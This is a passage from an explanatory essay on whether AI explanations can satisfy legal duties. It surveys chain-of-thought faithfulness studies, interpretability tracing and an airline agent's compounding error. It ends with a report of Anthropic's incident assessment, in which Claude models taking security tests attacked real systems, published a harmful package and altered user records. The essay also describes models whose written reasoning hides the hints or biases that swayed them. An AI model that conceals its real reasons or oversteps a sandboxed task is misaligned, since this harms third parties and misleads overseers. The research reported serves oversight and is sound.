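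The lender may not have the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that developers might withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

### Hints that change the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, designed the experiment that most later tests rely on. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models still gave orderly reasoning for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426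 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the hint.

Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to, but developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint. When the hint switched the answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful. Both models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

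*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted acknowledgements more generously, and that the model may have changed. A second way of scoring the same answers raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent. These rates are therefore better for comparing hints within one study than for tracking progress between studies.

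| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

If a bank's branch manager writes on a loan file that the applicant seems unreliable, that note, like the professor's opinion, could influence the model without appearing in the reasons it gives.

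A regulator would also want to know how often hints work in the first place. The share of answers with a hidden influence is

hidden influence = share of answers the hint changes × (1 − share of those that acknowledge it)

In Young's data, hints changed 44.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 22.4 per cent of Seed-1.6-Flash's. Qwen acknowledged the hint in 68.3 per cent of those cases and Seed in only 39.7 per cent. Despite Qwen's higher rate of acknowledgement, hints changed roughly 14 per cent of each model's answers without being acknowledged.

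Young also searched for keywords connected with the hints. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress what they recognise, but this is too strong, because the prompt asked for a choice among four options and a short reply has little reason to discuss anything else. The gap still matters to a lender, which is more likely to copy its letter to an applicant from the final answer than from the reasoning.

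Some researchers reject the test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might prompt a model to look harder at option C and find a good argument for it. The written argument would then have helped produce the answer. The explanation would still be incomplete. A refused applicant would want to know about the branch manager's note even if the model then found a better reason. Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them.

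### Where current models stand

Such influences would usually reach a lender's model through documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's politics. This evidence came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. It either stated the user's preference or implied it through material such as emails. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 per cent of answers matched the preference. For every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the evidence came from a tool rather than the user's message, and when the preference was implied rather than stated.

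Gema and colleagues tried instructing models to give their real reasons, telling them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The difference in hidden influence between tool results and user messages shrank for seven models and grew for four. For four of those seven, it shrank mostly because the models got worse at reporting the influence of user messages.

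No current figure for the leading closed models is comparable with the 25 per cent from 2025. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that those that report results measure faithfulness differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads the reasoning and judges, for example, whether a hint affected the answer. Such judgements were harder to make for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A letter based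 on the final answer might therefore have improved while the reasoning behind it became less useful to an auditor.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that a model's account omits something, but not what the model actually did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features". Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers mapped which features activated which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed some features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected from the map.

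When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it, which also differs from the schoolbook method.

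When a language model says it got 95 by carrying the 1, it gives a valid justification, since anyone who follows that method gets the same result, but it is a false account of the procedure the model used. This does no harm in arithmetic, because a reader can check the sum. But a borrower who is told she was refused a loan because her debts were too high has no independent calculation to check whether they decided the outcome.

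The written steps before an answer can be equally misleading. In one test, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said the result should be 4. Tracing showed that the model worked backwards from the 4 to choose a cosine of 0.8, then presented the multiplication as though it had produced the answer. In another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the trace matched the written calculation.

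Tracing can also confirm a stated reason. Given the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances, explaining that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active in the model before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. This is good evidence that the diagnosis Claude named had influenced its choice of question.

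Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the maps covered only a small fraction of what the model did. The method could not show why Claude had paid attention to the suggested 4. It also has trouble explaining why a feature stayed inactive, which a borrower may need to know if, for instance, a guarantor's letter made no difference. Most of the prompts were also far shorter than a loan file. An expert witness could use one of these maps to show that a stated reason was false, but a lender could not yet use the method to write thousands of letters to borrowers.

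### Reasons for loans and jobs

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions but that the models rarely cited in their reasoning. Seven models decided on job applications, loans and university admissions, the kinds of decision these laws cover. The researchers prepared two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it changed the results by a statistically significant amount but the models cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

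In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants of majority religions. Where the decision changed, the responses cited religion only 12.4 per cent of the time. In one pair, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing the loan, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness when approving it. A lender could have put either explanation in a letter as a specific reason. The letter would have stated the ratio correctly, but the applicant could not have learned from it that the model would also produce an argument for the opposite decision.

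Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally worded loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, without citing the wording as a reason. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing sex as a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the direction of an effect may partly reflect peculiarities of the test applications, and all seven models date from 2025. To test their method, they secretly instructed a model to favour certain traits, and the method detected 85 per cent of these planted preferences.

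These results are better evidence about a lender's decisions as a whole than about any one of them. The reported effect and significance level for religion imply that about 350 of the 2,500 loan decisions changed between versions, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Many of those changes may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each version only once and a language model can decide the same file differently on a second run. A regulator could act on the difference between 220 and 130, but a refused applicant could not tell from it whether religion had affected her own case. The lender could find out only by running both versions of her file many times.

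The lender would also have to think of testing religion. It can check a reason stated in a letter fairly easily, because it knows which fact to change, but it would have to guess at an omitted reason. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model read 30 applications for each task and propose factors to test, but this method works only for factors that the model proposes.

### When a model's account is informative

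*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* defends models' explanations by asking whether they help anyone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge cases from real data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure of success is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

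gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent counts as a gain of about a third, because it is 10 of the 30 points still available. Gains across the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had reached the same decision, even when those other models were stronger. This is the best evidence that an explanation requested after a decision can draw on something beyond the file, and it counts against dismissing such explanations as invention.

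Models' explanations of their own decisions still fall well short of the legal standard. Even the best explanations left almost two-thirds of the avoidable errors in predicting a model's decisions. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and towards four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. An applicant who relied on such an explanation would prepare for a rule the model does not follow.

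In another defence, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can leave its real reasoning out of its chain of thought when it could have answered without writing anything, but that this is much harder when the task requires the writing. On this view, hint experiments exaggerate the problem, because a model given the answer no longer needs to work it out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) supports part of the argument. It inserted errors into chains of thought to test whether they affected what followed, and found that the text's causal role depends on the difficulty of the task.

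A model's chain of thought can be necessary for reaching an answer and still leave out part of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model demonstrably needed its chain of thought, yet a monitor reading the text missed the behaviour it was looking for. In a loan decision, for example, a model might need to write out the monthly repayments to compare them with income, and every figure could be correct and necessary. But the model can judge whether 43 per cent of income is too much without writing anything, and religion or a formal tone could affect that judgement. The defence therefore works better for calculations, which an applicant can check anyway, than for the weighing of factors, which she most needs explained. It will also cover fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing. According to Davies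 and Bearman, the range of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can complete with no chain of thought has greatly expanded.

### People also misreport their reasons

In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. A loan officer's sincere explanation for refusing a loan may be no more accurate than a language model's, so it can seem unfair to demand more of the model.

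European law, however, demands more of an automated system than of a person. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions require an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but they don't require one from a loan officer who decides alone. American credit law treats human and automated decisions alike, and doesn't excuse an officer who is sincerely mistaken about the reasons. The comparison with people may explain why a wrong account is forgivable, but it isn't a legal defence for a lender that sends one.

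A language model's account of its reasons is also easier to test than a person's. Overnight, a lender can have a model decide the same loan file a hundred times, with a different religion in half of the copies and no memory of earlier attempts. This test is impossible with a loan officer, who would remember the file. Misreported reasons from people are often impossible to detect, but a lender that sends out a model's account untested has chosen not to check it.

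An organisation could therefore start from the model's account and test it on altered copies of the file, like any other justification. It could also vary facts that the account leaves out, beginning with those the law forbids it to use. The letter could then report the test results, which would be true of the model even if the model's own account was not. This would meet the lenient reading of the Court's standard but not the strict one, because nobody would have identified the principles by which the model weighed one fact against another.

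An untested chain of thought can still be worth sending to the applicant, provided the organisation tells her that it is untested. In the rejected manager's case, the filter misread her five years of leadership as one. If the language model had written a chain of thought, it might well have included the words "one year leading a team". She would have spotted the mistake immediately, whatever else had influenced her score.

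## An airline service agent and the explanation of a chain of actions

A passenger asks an airline's chat service to move her flight home from Friday to Saturday. She has a basic ticket for the outbound flight and a flexible one for the return, and the airline lets passengers change flexible tickets for free. A language-model agent handles her request in five steps and wrongly refuses it.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
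|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the airline's rules on changes | Passengers can change flexible tickets but not basic ones |
| 2 | Retrieves her booking and searches Saturday's flights | Outward basic, return flexible; seats free at 10.40 |
| 3 | Updates its notes | "Fare type: basic" |
| 4 | Asks a booking tool whether she can change, giving the fare type as basic | "Not permitted" |
| 5 | Replies to the passenger | |

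The agent tells her that the airline does not allow changes to basic tickets. This explanation states the rule correctly and probably describes the agent's last step faithfully, but it leaves out the one fact she needs, that the agent mistook her flexible ticket for a basic one.

### The step where the refusal began

The passenger learns of the refusal at step 5, when the agent has little left to decide. The agent makes its mistake at step 3, when it copies the fare type of the outward flight into its notes. At step 4 the tool correctly applies the airline's rule to the fare type it receives. If someone had corrected the note, the tool would have allowed the change and she would have flown on Saturday. To give her the true reason, the airline would therefore have to say that its system recorded her return ticket as basic, although she had bought a flexible one. She could prove the error in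 a minute with her receipt.

An engineer would add that the airline built the tool to take the fare type from the agent instead of from the booking, so a single copying error was enough to cause a refusal. A regulator with a hundred similar complaints would need to know this, although the passenger doesn't need it to get her flight.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write the trajectory of a run like this one as

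τ = (s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub>)

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the agent's internal state, including its notes; a<sub>t</sub> is the action it takes in that state; and o<sub>t</sub> is what it observes as a result. The agent's five steps are a<sub>0</sub> to a<sub>4</sub>, and the wrong note first appears in s<sub>3</sub>. The last two actions, a<sub>3</sub> and a<sub>4</sub>, both depend on that state.

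A credit model produces one output to explain, but an agent's trajectory contains many actions, and each needs its own explanation of why the agent chose it, given its state and the alternatives. Chaduvula and colleagues think SHAP and LIME could help explain a single step. An investigator would also need to know which tools the agent could have used and what state it was in, and would need some way to combine the explanations of separate steps into an account of the whole run. At step 4, an attribution method would probably assign almost all the responsibility to the words "fare type: basic", which would be correct but wouldn't help the passenger understand the decision.

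### Errors that carry forward

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), calls mistakes of this kind compounding errors. In its example, an agent sends a badly written query about a person to a database, gets incomplete data back, treats the data as complete, draws wrong conclusions and carries out the wrong tasks. Each later step can be reasonable given the one before, so a reviewer who works backward from the end of the run may find nothing odd for some time.

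Explanations of long runs get less reliable in a similar way. Suppose a run has ten steps, and an investigator explains each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that the whole account is correct is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To be 95 per cent sure of the whole account, the investigator would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure of each of the ten steps. This assumes that the explanations fail independently, which matters a good deal. With 95 per cent confidence in each step, the probability that the whole account is right would be 0.95 if the same missing record undermined every explanation, because all ten would succeed or fail together. It would be 0.50 if no two explanations ever failed in the same run.

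The passenger needs only one of the ten explanations, the one for the step that went wrong. But to be confident that the note at step 3 caused the refusal, an investigator must know enough about the other steps to rule them out.

An agent's state can also outlast the conversation. If the airline's agent keeps notes on its customers, the words "fare type: basic" may still be there next month, when the passenger asks for a refund. If that note led to a second refusal, the cause would lie in an earlier conversation that nobody thinks to check. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, warns about this in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents. A wrong fact in an agent's memory, whether picked up or invented, is likely to affect many decisions.

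The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. At present such a system might use only sources the company has approved, but a future one could choose its own and draw further inferences from them. The company might then struggle to find the original error or undo its effects. Data protection law lets people get wrong information about them corrected, but they must first know where it is. The airline passenger could check her booking and find it accurate while the agent's notes still contain the wrong fare.

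### Running the conversation again

A lender can test a stated reason by changing one fact in the applicant's file and running its model again. The airline would find this harder. By the time the passenger complains, Saturday's seats may be gone, so the same search would return different results. Running the agent again with live tools could also change or cancel a real booking.

The agent's own choices also vary. The AEPD notes that a single different token (a word or word fragment) or a delay in another system's reply can lead an agent to take different steps. It attributes this to operators having too little control over sources, software versions and memory, rather than to an unavoidable property of agents. It recommends recording the inputs to a decision, the data passed between steps and the settings that govern randomness, so that the organisation can use them to repeat the decision.

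With such records, the airline could restart the agent from different points in the run. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what it might find:

| Starting point | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The passenger's first message | 8 |
| After step 3, with the note unchanged | 99 |
| After step 3, with the note corrected | 2 |

From the first row alone, the airline might correctly conclude that its agent handles such requests well and that the passenger was unlucky, but this would not help her. The other two rows identify the note as the reason why her request was refused, and obtaining them doesn't require understanding the inside of the language model. They do not explain why the agent wrote "basic". To investigate that, the airline could list the return flight first in a copy of the booking and check whether the agent still made the mistake. If it didn't, it had probably copied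 whichever fare came first.

The third row is difficult to test in practice. Once someone corrects the note, the agent queries the booking tool about a flexible fare. It never made that query in the original run, so the records contain no response. The airline therefore needs a working copy of the tool, with the booking as it stood that day. Even a complete record of what happened is not always enough to test what would have happened otherwise.

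### Other agents and other companies

Suppose the airline's agent had passed the question about fares to a second agent, which read the booking, made the same mistake and reported only "not permitted". The first agent's records could then be complete but not mention a basic fare. In an arrangement described by Zhu and colleagues, one agent plans the work, another calls outside services and both use a shared memory, so an error could enter through either agent or the memory.

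According to the ICO, dividing a task among several specialised agents may give an organisation more accurate results but make it much harder to tell what data the agents are using and where they make decisions. The ICO also expects agents to communicate more with each other in ways that people cannot observe. It doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively and suggests that they may have to rely on supervisor agents, which someone would also need to check.

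These agents and tools may belong to different companies. One firm might supply the airline's agent, another the language model and a third the booking tool. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed such arrangements. It points out that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, in a tool call or a task the agent delegated, and that another company may control the logs.

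The AEPD assigns responsibility by asking what the relationship would be if the same companies worked together without an agent. A firm that supplies the whole agent as a service and handles passengers' data for the airline is a processor, meaning it acts on the airline's behalf. So is an outside language-model service that receives personal data as part of the task. By contrast, when a clinic's agent sends an insurer details of a patient's treatment costs, one controller is passing data to another. The airline has to work out and document these roles for every system involved.

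This works well for deciding whom the passenger should ask, nearly always the airline, but it does less to ensure that the airline can answer. If a separate company's agent had decided her fare type, that company might also owe her an explanation, by analogy with the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, provided the refusal was serious enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply.

Companies also have good reasons not to record everything. Jenkins and colleagues note that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The AEPD recommends that components serving several purposes, such as a shared language model, record only the origin and type of each request, and that the controller record the content separately for each purpose. An airline that limited the shared components' records in this way but didn't record the content separately would have no copy of the note.

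### What failed runs had in common

Chaduvula and colleagues compared attribution methods with a review of the trace (the record of an agent's actions and their results) as ways of explaining failures. They began with a task that suits attribution. Two models classified job advertisements as IT or not, and the researchers slightly altered the texts to see whether the ranking of the most influential words changed. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the ranking stays the same and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. A simple model based on word frequencies scored 0.86, and a small neural network scored 0.61.

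The researchers tested agents on two existing sets of tasks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service requests with tools for searching, rebooking and cancelling flights. In AssistantBench, an agent running on GPT-4.1 carried out 33 tasks that involved finding information on websites. GPT-5 then checked the trace of every run for any of six faults by the agent, without being told which runs had succeeded.

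The results for the airline tasks were:

| Fault | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Actions that did not fit the request | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Failure to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Unsuitable choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |

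Inconsistent state tracking means the agent's information about the situation no longer matches the facts, as when the passenger's agent recorded the wrong fare. This fault was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with it and 73.5 per cent of runs without it. Chaduvula and colleagues describe failures that develop slowly, in which the early steps look reasonable but inconsistencies build up until the agent makes a call it cannot recover from.

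Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. The researchers suggest that many of these errors were minor, and that the agents that made them may have been attempting more complex operations. An airline that searched its logs for failed tool calls would therefore miss cases like the passenger's, where every call worked as intended.

On the web tasks, choosing an unsuitable tool was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 identified this error in 48.4 per cent of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones.

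Finally, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, one for each fault, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. They used SHAP to rank the labels by their influence on the model's predictions. Actions that did not fit the request came first, narrowly ahead of inconsistent state tracking and incorrect use of tools. The ranking summarised which faults tended to accompany failure across many runs, but it could not locate the fault in any particular run. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution is useful for such summaries, but that explaining a single failure requires the trace. They also propose a standard way of packaging the evidence.

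### How much the figures support

The paper's conclusion is probably right, but the experiment could hardly have produced a different one. It applied SHAP to a small model rather than to the agent. The model's only inputs were six facts about each run, none of which recorded when anything happened. No method could have used that data to find the moment when an agent wrote down the wrong fare. A fairer test would have changed the agent's input text at each step, such as its notes or a search result, and recorded whether its next action changed.

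The 0.86 for the job advertisements also calls for some caution. It comes from a model that gives every word a weight, so anyone with access can read the weights directly and has little need for SHAP. The neural network, which is much harder to interpret, scored only 0.61. A ranking that stays the same when the text changes slightly may still be wrong.

The study's figures do not all agree with each other. Its table of outcomes lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the percentages for the faults fit 31 successes and 19 failures:

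| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| No inconsistency found | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Total | 19 | 31 | 50 |

For the web tasks, the same table of outcomes lists two successes in 33, or about 6 per cent, but gives an accuracy of 17.39 per cent. The main airline finding would hold even if three of the 31 successes were really failures, because inconsistent tracking would still be 2.1 to 5.5 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, depending on which three.

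The small number of runs is a bigger problem. If inconsistent tracking were unrelated to failure, a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But GPT-5 looked for six faults, and if they occur independently, the chance that at least one would show such a difference is about 15 per cent. The web tasks provide almost no evidence. Fifteen of the 33 runs had an unsuitable choice of tool, and two runs picked at random would both be free of it 29 per cent of the time.

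Even a reliable association would not prove that inconsistent notes cause failures. A request that involves three passengers and two changes of date is more likely to lead to inconsistent notes and also more likely to go wrong for other reasons. The airline could test for causation by correcting the notes partway through a run and then continuing it, which Chaduvula and colleagues did not do. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that a language model's judgements are partly subjective. GPT-5 was not given the outcomes, but it could often have guessed them from a conversation that ended badly. Both agents ran on models from spring 2025, and newer models may fail less often or in different ways.

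For the passenger, the most important limitation is that a label describes a whole run. From "inconsistent state tracking", the airline would know what sort of mistake to look for in her conversation, but somebody would still have to find the note. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models can locate the source of a failure. They collected records of failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and people marked the agent and the step responsible for each. The best automated methods identified the correct agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the correct step in 14.2 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but an airline should test any such tool on failures with known causes before sending its findings to customers.

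### What regulators in Spain and the UK expect

Neither the AEPD nor the ICO treats an agent as able to take responsibility for its mistakes. The ICO notes that organisations may try to blame agents for errors, but remain responsible for how they use personal information. Both regulators apply the existing rules on automated decisions. Those rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which raises the question of whether they apply in the passenger's case.

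According to the AEPD, an agent that finds events on the internet and sends employees summaries matching their interests falls outside Article 22. A decision is significant if it could seriously affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a lasting impact on them, or lead to their exclusion or discrimination. Refusing to move a flight by a day would not meet this test for most passengers, but it might for someone who then misses an operation, and the airline's agent would often have no access to that information.

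*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from Britain's ICO, sensibly recommends that an organisation making many similar decisions should apply the legal safeguards to all of them unless it is confident that it can distinguish the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not. An airline that cannot make that distinction would have to inform every refused passenger about the decision and let them contest it.

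The draft is less helpful about what counts as a decision. The ICO requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and excludes cases where a system only applies a rule a person set. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets software reject the others. The airline could argue that its managers decided passengers may not change basic tickets, and that the tool only applied their rule.

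This argument works for step 4 but not for the whole run. At step 3 the agent read a booking with two fares and wrongly concluded that one of them applied to the passenger's request. It makes more sense to treat the steps together as the system that made the decision, even though the airline might reply that copying a fare is not much of an evaluation. If the law looked only at the last mechanical step, an organisation could avoid the safeguards by having its agent interpret people's circumstances and then pass the result to a simple rule.

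The ICO's draft requires a person to review each decision before it takes effect, take account of the relevant data and have authority to change the outcome. Occasional spot checks are not enough. To notice the passenger's flexible ticket, an employee would need to see her booking as well as the agent's draft reply. The AEPD likewise expects reviewers to have enough time and access to facts that the automated decision did not consider.

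The Spanish guide calls for explainability audits of both the language model and the way the agents work together. These can include golden tests, which are fixed cases with known correct results that the organisation reruns whenever something changes. The airline could include a booking with two different fares. The guide also suggests that people set the main stages of a task and leave only the details to the agent, as a law firm might do with the stages of a court case. The organisation would then have fewer of the agent's choices to check when looking for an error.

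It also recommends controls on the information that agents pass to their tools. If the airline's tool had read the fare type from the booking, the wrong note would have done no harm at step 4. This would probably cost much less than any method of explaining refusals afterwards, and the passenger would not need to complain.

The British position is not final. The ICO says its January 2026 report on agents is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. It consulted on its draft guidance until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and that guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future of agentic AI* advises that businesses whose agents make decisions affecting consumers will probably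 also have to follow guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK.

The passenger may have a quicker remedy that doesn't depend on whether the refusal was significant. The agent's notes about her are personal data, and the AEPD expects organisations to design an agent's memory and logs so that people can obtain and correct the data held about them. If the airline had kept the notes, she could ask for a copy, and finding "fare type: basic" beside her return flight would show her what to dispute.

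## Logs, audit trails and model cards after an agent causes harm

When AI agents entered several organisations' computer systems in 2026, at least two of those organisations didn't notice until Anthropic, the agents' developer, told them. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes how four of its Claude models got into real systems during tests. Anthropic had transcripts of what the models wrote and did, and it could still run the models again. Few people investigating an agent will have better records, yet Anthropic withdrew its first explanation within six weeks.

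Each model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

### What the models did

The transcripts show most of what the models did. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, then downloaded and altered user records. An internal research model entered one outside system and later stopped without being told to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lost contact with its target and tried to abandon the test, but the command to do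 so failed, and the model then entered someone else's machine.

Anthropic needed more than one attempt to establish even these facts. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Shortly after publishing the September assessment, it corrected its statements about how long the package had been available and how many systems the research model had entered.

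### Why they did it

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the intrusions mainly as an operational failure. In their written reasoning, the models had mostly described the systems they found as part of the exercise, and Anthropic took this to be why they attacked. In September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

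Experiments with Mythos 5 had undermined those claims. Anthropic showed the results from the run one at a time to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, these doubts should have made the attack rarer. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by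 its original route.

The cause of the attack is less clear. Anthropic describes two tendencies, biased reasoning and recklessness, which summarise the behaviour well but do not explain its origin. A search through the training data found no single cause. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. But the translations can contain invented details, and Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

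The records are therefore good evidence that ordinary doubts did not hold Mythos 5 back, but they do not establish whether the model had, in some sense, recognised that it was harming a real company.

### What outsiders could find out

A harmed company would start with its own server logs. These might show a visit from an unfamiliar address, but probably not that an AI agent was behind it. Commercial agents can be hard to recognise too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents and found that only seven publish stable identifying details that a website can check. Six of the 30 identify themselves much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

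Anthropic published its reports and the transcript of Mythos 5's run. In July it said it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. Anyone can use the published transcript to check what Mythos 5 did and wrote. But the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind also required access to the model, and the interpretability work required access to the model's internal activity.

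According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR's agreement with Anthropic on these incidents provides for transcripts and staff interviews over an initial eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. Both arrangements depend on the developer's consent. A hacked company has no way to get comparable access unless a court or regulator helps it.

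### A right to explanation without a decision

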